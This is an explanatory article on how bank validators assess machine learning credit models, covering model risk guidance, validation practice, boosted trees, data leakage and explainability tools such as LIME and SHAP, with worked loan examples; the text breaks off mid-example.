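# Can bank model validators judge machine learning models? Skills, explainability tools and what supervisors have found

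## What do model validators do, and what do they have to know?

Model validation is how a bank checks its own statistical models before relying on them and at intervals afterwards. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to stop and which transfers to report as possible money laundering. Validators, who are people who did not build the model, check whether its design is sound, whether it performs as intended and whether the bank uses it within proper limits. Since the late 2010s, banks have built many of these models with machine learning, in which a computer searches past data for a pattern instead of fitting a short formula that an analyst has chosen. Validators who trained on those formulas now have to judge machine learning models.

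The European Union's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), lists credit scoring, fraud detection and the monitoring of transactions for money laundering among the main uses of AI, alongside routine tasks such as preparing meeting minutes. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of British financial firms in the Bank of England's latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), had adopted AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75 per cent, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Those figures cover all uses of AI, from credit models to meeting minutes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) breaks adoption down by use, and found that 54 per cent of respondents had AI for credit risk modelling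 at the pilot stage or beyond, and 58 per cent had it for fraud detection. A credit model in a pilot may still be some way from being used to reject real applicants.

### A loan model and what can go wrong with it

An imaginary bank offers personal loans of £10,000. Its analysts build a model that uses the application form and the applicant's credit record to estimate the probability *p* that the applicant will default. A loan that the customer repays earns the bank £600, and a loan that goes bad costs it £6,000. The bank breaks even when 600(1 − *p*) = 6,000*p*, where *p* is about 9.1 per cent, so it lends to anyone whose estimate is below that.

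Now suppose the model gives a group of applicants an 8 per cent chance of default, but 12 per cent of them default. Every approval followed the rules, yet the bank loses £192 per loan on average instead of making the £72 it expected. Over 10,000 loans, an expected profit of £720,000 becomes a loss of £1.92 million.

This danger is called model risk. The three US banking agencies define it, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. They add that even an accurate model can carry a lot of model risk if the bank misuses it. Our bank would face this risk if it used its personal-loan model, which works, to assess small businesses. The British definition, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), is broader and also covers breaches of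 law and damage to the bank's reputation.

Before anyone tests the loan model, it needs an entry in the model inventory, the bank's register of its models. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects an entry to record the model's purpose, how staff actually use it, the range of data within which it should perform, its known limitations, the open findings against it, who validated it and when they will next do so. The bank uses the inventory to decide which models to validate, so a model that nobody registered may never be validated.

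The bank then ranks the model by importance. British supervisors want two ratings, materiality and complexity. Materiality covers the model's size (how much money, how many customers) and purpose. Complexity covers the data, the method and, for newer techniques, how hard it is to understand why the model gives its answers. A model that approves thousands of loans a month ranks high on materiality, unlike one that forecasts calls to the help desk. If the analysts built the loan model with machine learning, its complexity rating probably goes up as well. The rank determines how deeply and how often validators check the model, so a model ranked too low gets a light check from people who have no particular reason to worry about it. For that reason, validators are also supposed to reassess the rank.

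Banks divide this responsibility among what they call the three lines. The first line is the lending business, which builds and uses the model. The second is the risk function, which includes the validators. The third is internal audit, which checks both. Auditors do not normally repeat the validation. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Auditing Model Risk Management* describes their role as assuring senior management and the board that the system of controls works. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects them to verify that the validators have the necessary experience and expertise, which is difficult for an auditor who has never fitted a machine learning model.

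### The three parts of validation

The developers hand over their data, code and documentation to the validators. British supervisors expect the documents to let an outside expert understand how the model operates and reproduce its results. The validation that follows has had the same three parts since the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) is a useful guide to what validators do in each part, written from experience of managing model risk under SR 11-7.

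**Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the model's design gives good reason to expect it to work on these applicants. The validator starts with the data. If some applicants have no income on file, it matters whether the gaps are random or cluster in certain groups, such as people who work for cash. A negative credit score is an error, but an income of £2 million may be correct, so somebody has to check it. A subtler problem is that the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. It doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, yet the new model will score everyone who applies. The validator has to notice this difference between the development data and future applicants, and say how much it matters.

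Validators next check the features, which are the model's input variables. A higher income, for example, should not make an applicant look riskier if everything else is equal. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default in the raw data but turn out not to be a cause once income and credit history are taken into account. Validators then examine the method by comparing the model with simpler alternatives. If a plain formula predicts almost as well, the developers will struggle to justify anything more elaborate. Validators also rebuild the model on different samples of the data, and with different random starting points, to see whether its performance holds up. The US agencies now accept that for some models, reviewing the theory is less practical than benchmarking or using measures of interpretability. Validators then turn to explainability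 tools, which estimate how much each feature affected a model's output.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's estimates with what happened. Before launch, the validator uses old loans that the developers held back when building the model. Suppose 1,000 of those borrowers had an estimated default risk of 8 per cent. The model would predict 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 8.6 from chance alone. Chance could easily explain 88 defaults, but 120 would be more than four and a half standard deviations above the prediction, which would mean something is wrong.

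The calculation may also be wrong, because the formula treats borrowers as independent of one another and in a recession they default together. A validator who knows only the formula will blame the model for defaults caused by the economy. Validators also have to recognize when the model is at fault, since they would never find a bad model if they always blamed the economy.

A model can also be accurate overall but wrong for one group of borrowers. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, as the model implied, but 32 of them were among the 200 who were self-employed and 48 were among the 800 on a salary. The true default rates are 16 and 6 per cent, and at 16 per cent the bank loses £456 per loan. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore put the search for weak spots first in outcomes analysis, ahead of tests of how reliable the outputs are and how well the model performs when inputs are noisy or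 conditions change.

The validators write up their findings and make a recommendation, and a separate person or committee approves the model or sends it back. In this case, the validators might recommend approval on condition that a loan officer decides every application from a self-employed person until the developers fix the fault. Validation normally comes before first use. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies allow it to come later in urgent cases, provided the bank takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

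**Ongoing monitoring** begins once the model is live. A routine but important early task is to confirm that the bank's systems calculate what the validators tested, with the same inputs in the same units. After that, monitoring is used to detect change. The applicants may change, for example because the bank has started to advertise on a price-comparison site and now attracts younger people (data drift). Or the applicants may look the same on paper, but rents have risen and a given income no longer protects against default as well as it did (concept drift). The lending business can run much of this monitoring itself, while the validators judge whether it is good enough.

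In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to review each model at least once a year. The 2026 text sets no interval, and the British principles base it on the model's rank. Our bank still reviews each model yearly. At the first review, the validators have twelve months of applications and the first defaults, though many of the loans are too recent to have defaulted yet. They check whether the developers have dealt with the earlier findings and whether last year's conclusions still hold. This review is typically lighter than the first validation, so a misunderstanding in that validation can go unnoticed through several reviews.

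### Effective challenge

A validator could do everything above without any effect on the model, so supervisors also ask for effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The idea dates from SR 11-7, where the Federal Reserve made it depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". Under the fuller 2026 wording, the people who carry out the challenge need "appropriate expertise" so that their criticism has substance, "sufficient independence" to stay objective, and enough "organizational standing and influence" to get the model changed.

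In the loan example, expertise means being able to find the model's problem with self-employed applicants. Independence means that the validator's bonus does not depend on the launch date; the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests separate reporting lines and incentives. Standing means that if the head of lending wants to launch anyway, the validator can appeal to more senior managers and, if necessary, the board.

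Independence, standing and expertise cannot make up for one another. A validator who has perfect independence and direct access to the board but does not understand the model cannot review it, and can only approve it on trust or refuse it on suspicion. A bank can create independence and standing by changing its reporting lines, but expertise is relative to the model under review. Suppose the lending business uses a scorecard, a traditional model that adds up points for a handful of borrower characteristics. It then replaces the scorecard with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The validators are the same people with the same independence and standing, but they now have less of the expertise they need.

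The Prudential Regulation Authority says validators need technical expertise and familiarity with the line of business. Validating the loan model takes both, because a statistician who knows nothing about lending may overlook the applicants the bank refused, while a lender who doesn't know statistics may mistake 88 defaults for a failure of the model. Validators also need to know the particular method well enough to think of a test the developers did not run, since rerunning the developers' own tests mostly just reproduces their results.

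The people who know a model best are usually its builders, so it is hard to find a validator who is both expert and independent. SR 11-7 recognised this and allowed developers and users to do some validation work themselves, so long as an independent party critically reviewed and added to that work. This is sensible, but it depends a good deal on the reviewer's ability to tell a rigorous test from one that merely makes the model look good.

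### Competence, capacity and access

Reviewers can fall short in different ways, but bankers often treat these as a single problem, which they call a "skills shortage" or a "lack of resources."

A competence gap exists when a reviewer does not know enough to judge a model or the tests run on it. For example, a validator with ten years of experience with scorecards might receive a gradient-boosted model and a chart that ranks its features by importance. Income and missed payments rank highest, which seems reasonable, so she approves the model. She does not know that such charts show how strongly each feature influences the model's predictions, but not in which direction. The chart would look just as reasonable if the model treated some higher earners as worse risks.

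A capacity gap means that validators know enough but have too little time. If five validators each work 45 weeks a year and a full validation takes one of them eight weeks, they can complete about 28 a year. If 40 models are due, either about 12 have to wait or all 40 get a less thorough check.

An access gap means that the reviewer does not get the code, data or documentation, usually because a vendor owns the model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold all of these, but still expect the bank to understand the product's design and to test it. The bank can still carry out outcomes analysis and monitoring by comparing the vendor's scores with its own customers' repayments, but the missing material makes conceptual soundness harder to assess. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, relayed figures from the latest British survey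 that suggest how common the problem is. Third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. These answers were self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. The figures also don't show whether the other firms lacked a deep understanding because vendors withheld information or because their staff could not have followed it anyway.

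The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A competence gap calls for training, recruits with other skills, or a rule that the business may use only methods its validators can judge. A capacity gap calls for more staff, more automation or fewer models. An access gap is largely a contract problem, so the bank has to negotiate for documents and testing rights before it buys, or buy elsewhere. The wrong remedy can make things worse. If our bank hired ten more scorecard specialists, they would clear the backlog by approving models faster, though none of them would understand those models. Training temporarily reduces capacity, since a validator on a three-month course validates nothing during that time. Getting the source code from a vendor helps very little if no one on the second line can read it.

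## Why is a machine learning credit model harder to check than a scorecard?

Even with the code, the data and plenty of time, our bank's validators will find gradient-boosted trees harder to validate than a scorecard, because there is far more to check and very little of it can be interpreted on its own.

### Thirteen coefficients or 8,000 leaf values

A scorecard with 12 features is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default *p* with this formula:

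log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₁₂*x*₁₂

Each *x* is a feature, such as income, and each β is the coefficient, or weight, on that feature. With the constant β₀ that makes 13 numbers, and a validator can check the sign and size of every one. Suppose the coefficient on missed payments is 0.4. It is positive, so missed payments raise the estimated risk, as they should. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.4, or about 1.5. One missed payment raises an applicant's estimated risk of default from 8 per cent to 11.5 per cent, well above the 9.1 per cent at which the bank stops lending. If the validator thinks this is too harsh, she can raise it with the developers.

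The formula for gradient-boosted trees looks just as short:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *F*₀ + η[*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*₅₀₀(*x*)]

Here *F*₀ is a starting value, each *f* is a small decision tree, and η is the learning rate, a number such as 0.05 that shrinks each tree's contribution. A tree of depth four puts every applicant through four yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below £30,000. It has up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of these tests, called splits, and 16 end points, called leaves, each with its own value. Five hundred trees therefore have up to 7,500 splits and 8,000 leaf values.

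The computer builds the trees one after another. It starts by giving every past borrower the same estimate, the overall default rate. If that is 8 per cent, a borrower who defaulted has an error of 0.92 and a borrower who repaid has an error of −0.08. The computer then searches the features and cut-offs for the splits that best separate positive errors from negative ones. Suppose 100 borrowers land in one leaf and 20 of them defaulted. Their errors add up to 12. The usual method divides this by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 7.36, to get a leaf value of 1.63. Multiplying that by the learning rate keeps the step deliberately small, and their estimate rises from 8 per cent to 8.6 per cent. The computer then recalculates everybody's errors, fits the second tree to them, and repeats the process until it has 500 trees.

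This means that tree 137 makes sense only as a correction to the first 136, so a validator can read it but can't judge it by itself. In *XtracTree*, Charlier and Makarenkov (2021) describe a program that the National Bank of Canada uses to turn a random forest into a list of if-then rules for its validators. A random forest is a model that combines independently built trees. They say the program cut the working days needed to put AI into production by up to half. They also say that predictions from XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular boosting programs, are often hard to validate. A similar list for our bank's model would have 8,000 rules, 500 of which would apply to any one applicant.

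### Conceptual soundness

Lenders know roughly what the coefficients of a scorecard should look like. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression to customer accounts at Nykredit, a Danish lender, and ends up with three features. As lenders would expect, the coefficient is negative for available funds and positive for gearing (credit limits divided by available funds). The coefficient for relative overdraft is also negative, which would be surprising if the data didn't record overdrafts as negative numbers. A validator could check all three signs against the feature definitions in a few minutes.

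With boosted trees, a validator has no coefficient to compare with theory. If the computer used our 12 features equally often, income would appear in 625 splits, raising the estimated risk in some places and lowering it in others. The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021), which covers the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, warns that it may be a challenge to find the "clear economic theory and assumptions behind the model". Explainability tools such as SHAP and LIME can help. The validator can also test the direction of income's effect herself by taking 1,000 real applications, raising the income on each in steps while changing nothing else, and counting how often the estimated risk goes up. For this she has to know enough about lending to say in advance which way each feature should work, and to recognise a genuine exception. For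 example, a very high income on an application for a small, expensive loan may have been made up.

Trees also combine features in ways that nobody specified. In a scorecard, income counts the same for everyone unless an analyst adds an interaction, a term that lets its effect depend on another feature. One path through a tree of depth four can involve four features, and 12 features make 781 possible groups of two, three or four. A model might link a long stay at one address to lower risk, except for people under 25 with a store card. That pattern could be real, since many of them live with their parents, or it could be a coincidence among 40 borrowers. The validator needs to know that a tree's depth limits the interactions it can contain. She can then refit the model with trees of depth one, which can't combine features at all. If the new model predicts nearly as well, the interactions add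 little and the bank could drop them. If it predicts much worse, she has to find the combinations responsible and check how borrowers with those combinations repaid in fresh data.

Some combinations of features may stand in for a trait that the law forbids lenders to use. Part-time work and a gap of several months in earnings are each a weak hint that an applicant is a woman, but together they are a much stronger one. A validator who checks the 12 features one by one will find nothing to object to. A better test is to train a second model to predict applicants' sex from those features, and then compare approvals and later defaults for men and women. The validator needs some knowledge of discrimination law to interpret the results, and data on the trait itself, which many lenders do not hold. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites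 evidence of bias in scorecards too, and evidence that machine learning models are especially vulnerable to it.

Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how the computer fits the model, such as the number of trees, their depth and the learning rate. The choice matters a great deal. A single tree of depth two can make only four different predictions, as the EBA points out, while one of depth ten can make 1,024. Developers usually have the computer fit the model with, say, 200 combinations of settings and keep whichever predicts best for borrowers left out of the fitting. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

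The best of 200 scores is partly luck. Suppose every combination has a true AUC of 0.780, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.005. If those errors were independent, the winner would score about 0.794, and the developers would report an improvement that doesn't exist. In practice the errors are correlated because the combinations are tested on the same borrowers, which makes the effect smaller. For this reason the EBA says developers need three samples: a training sample to fit the model, a validation sample to choose the settings and a test sample to measure performance. (Despite its name, the validation sample is for the developers, not the validators.) *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such tests, adds that the test sample must not influence any other choice, including when to stop training and where to put the cut-off.

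A validator trained on scorecards may never have had to ask how many times the developers looked at the test sample. The EBA expects banks to train validation staff in the extra statistics that machine learning models require. The surest check is to score the finished model once, on borrowers whose records the developers have never had. Changing the settings slightly also helps. If a model with 450 trees does much worse than one with 500, the developers probably chose settings that worked by chance.

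### Outcomes analysis

Boosting with enough trees will fit the peculiarities of individual past borrowers, which is called overfitting. A model with 13 coefficients is much less able to do this. Testing a boosted model on loans that the developers held back should expose overfitting, but the test will miss much of it if they chose those loans at random.

Splitting data at random into training and test samples can overstate a model's performance, partly because the same customers can appear in both. If the bank keeps monthly records, a customer's March record may be in the training sample and her April record in the test sample, so the model is tested on something very close to what it was fitted on. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail bank customers, put a three-month buffer between training and test data to prevent this. A random split also draws both samples from the same economy.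 *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) found much higher AUCs when researchers split their data at random and used predictors from the same period as the outcome. The exaggeration was especially large in 2009, when forecasting was hard and a bank would have badly needed a reliable forecast. The gap can be smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random and time-ordered tests on 14 datasets with real dates and found that the random tests overstated performance by 0.023 on average. It found random tests adequate for typical datasets with no time order.

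Validators therefore want an out-of-time test, which uses later borrowers than the developers had. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets, points out that splitting loans by date is not enough without a gap for outcomes to become known. If our bank counts defaults over 12 months, it won't know the full outcome of a loan made in December 2024 until December 2025. A fair test that starts with loans from January 2025 therefore needs a model fitted on loans made no later than December 2023. *PaMIR* also warns about columns that lenders fill in after the event. A model that predicts default from the amount later recovered from the defaulter will do very well in testing but be useless for new applicants. To catch this, a validator has to know when the bank's staff record each item, and she is more likely to learn that from the collections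 department than from training in statistics.

A carefully built boosted model can pass a test on data from a later period. Brunholm and colleagues fitted their models on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on borrowers from 2021 to 2024. Compared with the earlier random test, AUC fell by 0.0088 for the boosted trees and by 0.0079 for the logistic regression. Both falls are small, despite a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates in between.

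Boosted trees can also be sensitive to small differences in the data. Every split is a sharp threshold, so an applicant on £29,999 may get a noticeably different estimate from one on £30,001. Sudjianto and Zhang attribute this to overfitted trees, extreme values in the training data and interactions that amplify noise in weak features. They recommend adding small random changes to the inputs to see how much the predictions move. The validator needs some idea of how accurately people report their incomes to decide how big those changes should be.

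If a model fails one of these tests, somebody has to find out why. If a scorecard underestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, its developers can look for a missing term or a coefficient that is too small. The EBA notes that when nobody properly understands how the inputs lead to the estimate, it is harder to explain a fall in performance and to tell how much of it is due to the economic cycle. A validator may therefore be able to prove that a boosted-tree model has a fault but not be able to say what the developers should change.

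### Ongoing monitoring

When developers refit a scorecard, a validator can compare the 13 old coefficients with the 13 new ones. This doesn't work with boosted trees, because a small change in the data can alter an early split, and every later tree then corrects different errors. Two versions may share hardly any splits and still give almost the same estimates.

Banks can also retrain these models automatically and often. If our bank did so every month and gave each version the full eight-week validation, the work would take 96 weeks a year, more than two validators can supply. In practice, the validators would approve one version and check later ones only briefly. The EBA worries about such "interim model versions", in which the weight on a feature may even change sign. It suggests that constant retraining can hide permanent overfitting, and that banks should ask whether a retraining with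 little effect is necessary.

In practice, the validator scores a fixed set of 10,000 applications with the old and new versions and compares the decisions. The average estimate might stay at 8 per cent while 600 applicants move from one side of the 9.1 per cent limit to the other. She then checks who those applicants are. If most of the newly refused are self-employed, the bank has changed its lending policy without anyone deciding to. She also has to set in advance how many changed decisions call for a full validation, so she must know how much two versions differ through chance alone. She can measure this by refitting the same model on the same data with different random starting points.

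### The case for worrying less

A bank can test whether a model predicts well without understanding how it works. It can score several thousand new borrowers, wait a year and count the defaults, and this works as well for a model with 8,000 leaf values as for one with 13 coefficients. It can also compare the model with the old scorecard on the same people. This is a strong test of prediction, and a validator who has good out-of-time results should give them more weight than her unease about the mechanism. But the results apply only to the kinds of borrower and the economic conditions in the test. If the bank starts lending to students, or interest rates double, she has no relevant results and must work out from the model itself what it is likely to do. The test also takes a year, and the bank may have made thousands of loans by then.

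Scorecards also involve judgements that are not visible in the coefficients. The three features in Brunholm and colleagues' logistic regression came from 50 candidates: five measures over five periods, for both the borrower and the household. A computer search added whichever feature improved the AUC most and stopped when the next one would have added less than 0.05 percentage points. Before that, the researchers had capped extreme values and set a minimum of 1,000 kroner for available funds when calculating gearing. These choices are reasonable, but a validator would not discover them by checking only the signs of the coefficients.

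The logistic regression's use of month-end figures turned out to matter. This is standard practice in Denmark, but it discards whatever happens during the month. When the researchers put daily figures into a more elaborate linear model, its AUC was 0.8996, against 0.8940 for boosted trees on monthly figures, though chance could explain that difference. This model's coefficients vary over time, and one looked wrong at first because having more money three months ago raised the estimated risk. The model was comparing past funds with present funds, so people whose money was running out got higher estimates. Checking a coefficient's sign can therefore take some thought even in a linear model. The EBA accepts that there is no clear line between simple and advanced models, since a regression with enough squared and higher-order terms also becomes hard to follow.

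### How much accuracy does machine learning add?

In 2025 the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added to its guide for banks' internal models an expectation that a machine learning model's performance should justify its complexity. Recent comparisons differ on how much machine learning improves performance.

| Study and test | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, boosted trees | Difference |
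|---|---|---|---|
| Brunholm and colleagues, random test | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.004 |
| Brunholm and colleagues, later borrowers | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.003 |
| Baesens and colleagues, XGBoost | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.011 |
| Baesens and colleagues, CatBoost | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.035 |
| Liashkov and colleagues, random test | 0.725 | 0.785 | 0.060 |
| Liashkov and colleagues, outcomes arrive late | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.036 |

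A difference of 0.004 means the model puts four more pairs of borrowers in every thousand in the right order, and 0.060 means 60 more. The Nykredit figures come from a single bank, but they are the closest to our case because they use real customers and a test on later years. Baesens and colleagues averaged results over 14 datasets, and the gain depended heavily on which boosting program they used. When they compared the best models of each type, CatBoost and logistic regression did not differ significantly on a standard test, but 14 datasets are too few to conclude that the two are equal.

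The largest gains in the table depend partly on three of the 19 datasets in Liashkov and colleagues' benchmark. These three cover bankruptcies of Polish companies and come from one source, and boosted trees did extraordinarily well on them. Across the other 16, the trees' average lead works out at about 0.028 in the random test and 0.008 when outcomes arrive late. The researchers, who work for zypl.ai, a developer of synthetic-data generators, did not tune either model. They also shuffled the loans, so their figures don't show how the models would perform in a changing economy. *TabReD* (2024), which used datasets from several industries, tested on later periods and found that XGBoost's lead over other methods shrank. However, *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports that models made of many trees consistently beat logistic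 regression.

Boosted trees seem to need plenty of data. In Liashkov and colleagues' benchmark, logistic regression was slightly ahead when fewer than 300 past outcomes were available, but behind by 0.053 with 3,000 to 9,999. Baesens and colleagues gradually removed defaults from six large datasets. CatBoost led by 0.770 to 0.716 at a default rate of 15 per cent, but was slightly behind, by 0.683 to 0.689, at 0.25 per cent. A bank with a new product or very safe borrowers may therefore gain nothing from the model that is harder to check.

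AUC also measures only how well the estimates rank borrowers, while our bank lends according to the size of the estimates. In Baesens and colleagues' tests, logistic regression was more accurate on size. Its average estimate was within 0.08 percentage points of the actual default rate, whereas CatBoost overestimated by 1.27 points on average, though the direction varied between datasets. An error of that size would turn a true risk of 8 per cent into an estimate of 9.3 per cent, and our bank would refuse a loan on which it could expect to make £72. If someone notices the error, developers can correct it by recalibrating the estimates.

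The best model in that study was TabPFN-3, which its makers train in advance on a large collection of other tables. It reached an AUC of 0.764 but underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. A validator would have to judge both the pretrained model, which the bank did not build, and the bank's own data that the model uses.

Even a small improvement in ranking borrowers can be worth having. If it let our bank replace 20 defaulters among 10,000 borrowers with people who repay, the bank would earn an extra £132,000. But if the bank expects 8 per cent of borrowers to default and 12 per cent do, as in the earlier example, its profit is £2.64 million less than expected, 20 times the gain. A scorecard can contain the same error, so the extra difficulty of checking boosted trees matters if it makes validators more likely to miss it. None of these comparisons measured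 how often validators miss such errors.

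## What do explainability tools compute, and when do they mislead?

A validator who cannot interpret 8,000 leaf values can still experiment on the model by changing an application, scoring it again and seeing how far the estimate moves. Post-hoc explainability tools run thousands of such experiments on a finished model and summarize the results as a curve or as one number for each feature. Four common tools are partial dependence plots, permutation importance, LIME and SHAP. In their usual form, all four score some applications that no real customer would submit, and this causes many of their problems.

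### Partial dependence plots and permutation importance

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average estimate changes with one feature. To draw one for income, the computer takes, say, 5,000 real applications and sets every applicant's income to £15,000, leaving everything else alone. It scores all 5,000 and averages the estimates. It then does the same with £20,000, £25,000 and so on, and joins up the averages. The height of the curve at income *v* is

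PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *z*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of applications, *f* is the model, *z*ᵢ stands for all of applicant *i*'s other features, and Σ adds up the estimates for the *n* applicants.

This resembles the validator's earlier test of income's direction, but she counted applicants one by one, while the plot averages them, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a higher income lowers the estimate by two points for half the applicants and raises it by two points for the other half, the curve is flat and income seems not to matter. Plotting applicants separately avoids this. Jung and Bracke, who worked at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, did so in 2019 with models fitted to 6 million British mortgages. In the linear model, the effect of a borrower's interest rate on the estimated risk formed a straight line. In the machine learning model, the dots rose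 and fell with no clear pattern, and gave no indication of what the model would do at interest rates above those in the data.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. To find the importance of income, for example, the computer measures the AUC on test data, shuffles the income column so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and measures the AUC again. If the AUC falls from 0.780 to 0.750, the importance of income is 0.030. Usually the computer repeats the shuffle several times and averages the drops. The result doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the model's score, and it doesn't explain any individual decision.

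Both tools change one feature without changing the others related to it. Setting everyone's income to £100,000 gives students that income too. The textbook chapter *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* gives a bicycle-hire example in which shuffling the days of the week produces a Wednesday that is not a working day. In our bank's data, shuffling the loan amount might produce a £10,000 loan with a monthly repayment of £20. The boosted trees will score that application, but the training data contained nothing like it, so the score is more or less arbitrary. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate the problem.

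### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, to explain one prediction at a time. Suppose our bank refuses an applicant whose estimated risk is 11 per cent. LIME generates several thousand variations on her application, scores them all with the bank's model, and gives the most weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a short linear formula to the scores and reports the coefficients. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the formula *g* that minimises

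Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered application, *f*(*z*) is the model's estimate for it and *g*(*z*) is the short formula's estimate. The sum runs over all the altered applications. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the altered application and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity and might limit the formula to four features.

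The user chooses σ, and the choice can change the answer greatly. Suppose the estimated risk drops by two points at an income of £30,000 and is flat on either side, as can easily happen with trees. For an applicant with that income, a straight line fitted to evenly spread incomes within £1,000 of hers falls by 1.5 points per £1,000, while one fitted to incomes within £10,000 falls by 0.15 points per £1,000. A validator could conclude from the first line that income matters enormously and from the second that it hardly matters, and neither line would show the step.

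Ribeiro and his co-authors warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the short formula fits the altered applications and presenting the result with the explanation. A validator should ask for that result before looking at any coefficients.

In an example from the same paper, a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism was right about 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. Using LIME, the researchers found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A validator could catch a leaked column in a credit model in the same way. If the amount later recovered from defaulters dominates the explanations, she has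 found a serious error, even if the tool ranks all the other features wrongly.

### SHAP

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. SHAP starts from the average, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each with the change that follows. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. The value for feature *i* is

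φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and |*F*| is its size. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. The sum Σ runs over all such groups, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is the group with *i* added. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when *i* is also known.

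Our model's 12 features can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, though the formula uses only 4,096 groups of features. Programs usually take samples or use shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

An applicant's SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output for her and its average output. For boosted trees, the output is usually the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For a scorecard whose features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so a validator could work it out from the scorecard. If the coefficient on missed payments is 0.4 and the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, someone who has missed three gets 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.

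To summarise a whole model, the computer averages the sizes of each feature's SHAP values over many applicants, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and ranks the features by that average. This produces the kind of chart that misled the scorecard specialist earlier.

SHAP values also don't show how features combine. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of applicants who are under 25 and have a store card, and nothing for anyone else. Compared with a 40-year-old without a card, a 22-year-old with one gets SHAP values of 0.5 for age and 0.5 for the card. A second model that adds 0.5 for being under 25 and 0.5 for having a card would give this applicant the same SHAP values, but it would add 0.5 for a 22-year-old without a card, while the first model would add nothing. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that explanations resemble the summaries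 statisticians make of large datasets. That seems a sensible way for a validator to read them, since very different datasets can have the same average.

### Three models that always agree

Suppose our bank buys records of missed payments from two credit reference agencies, and the agencies always agree. Each of the two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is scaled to be 0 for the average customer and 1 for the customer in question. One model calculates the score as 2*x*₁ and another as *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both models give every customer the same score, which is 2 for this customer.

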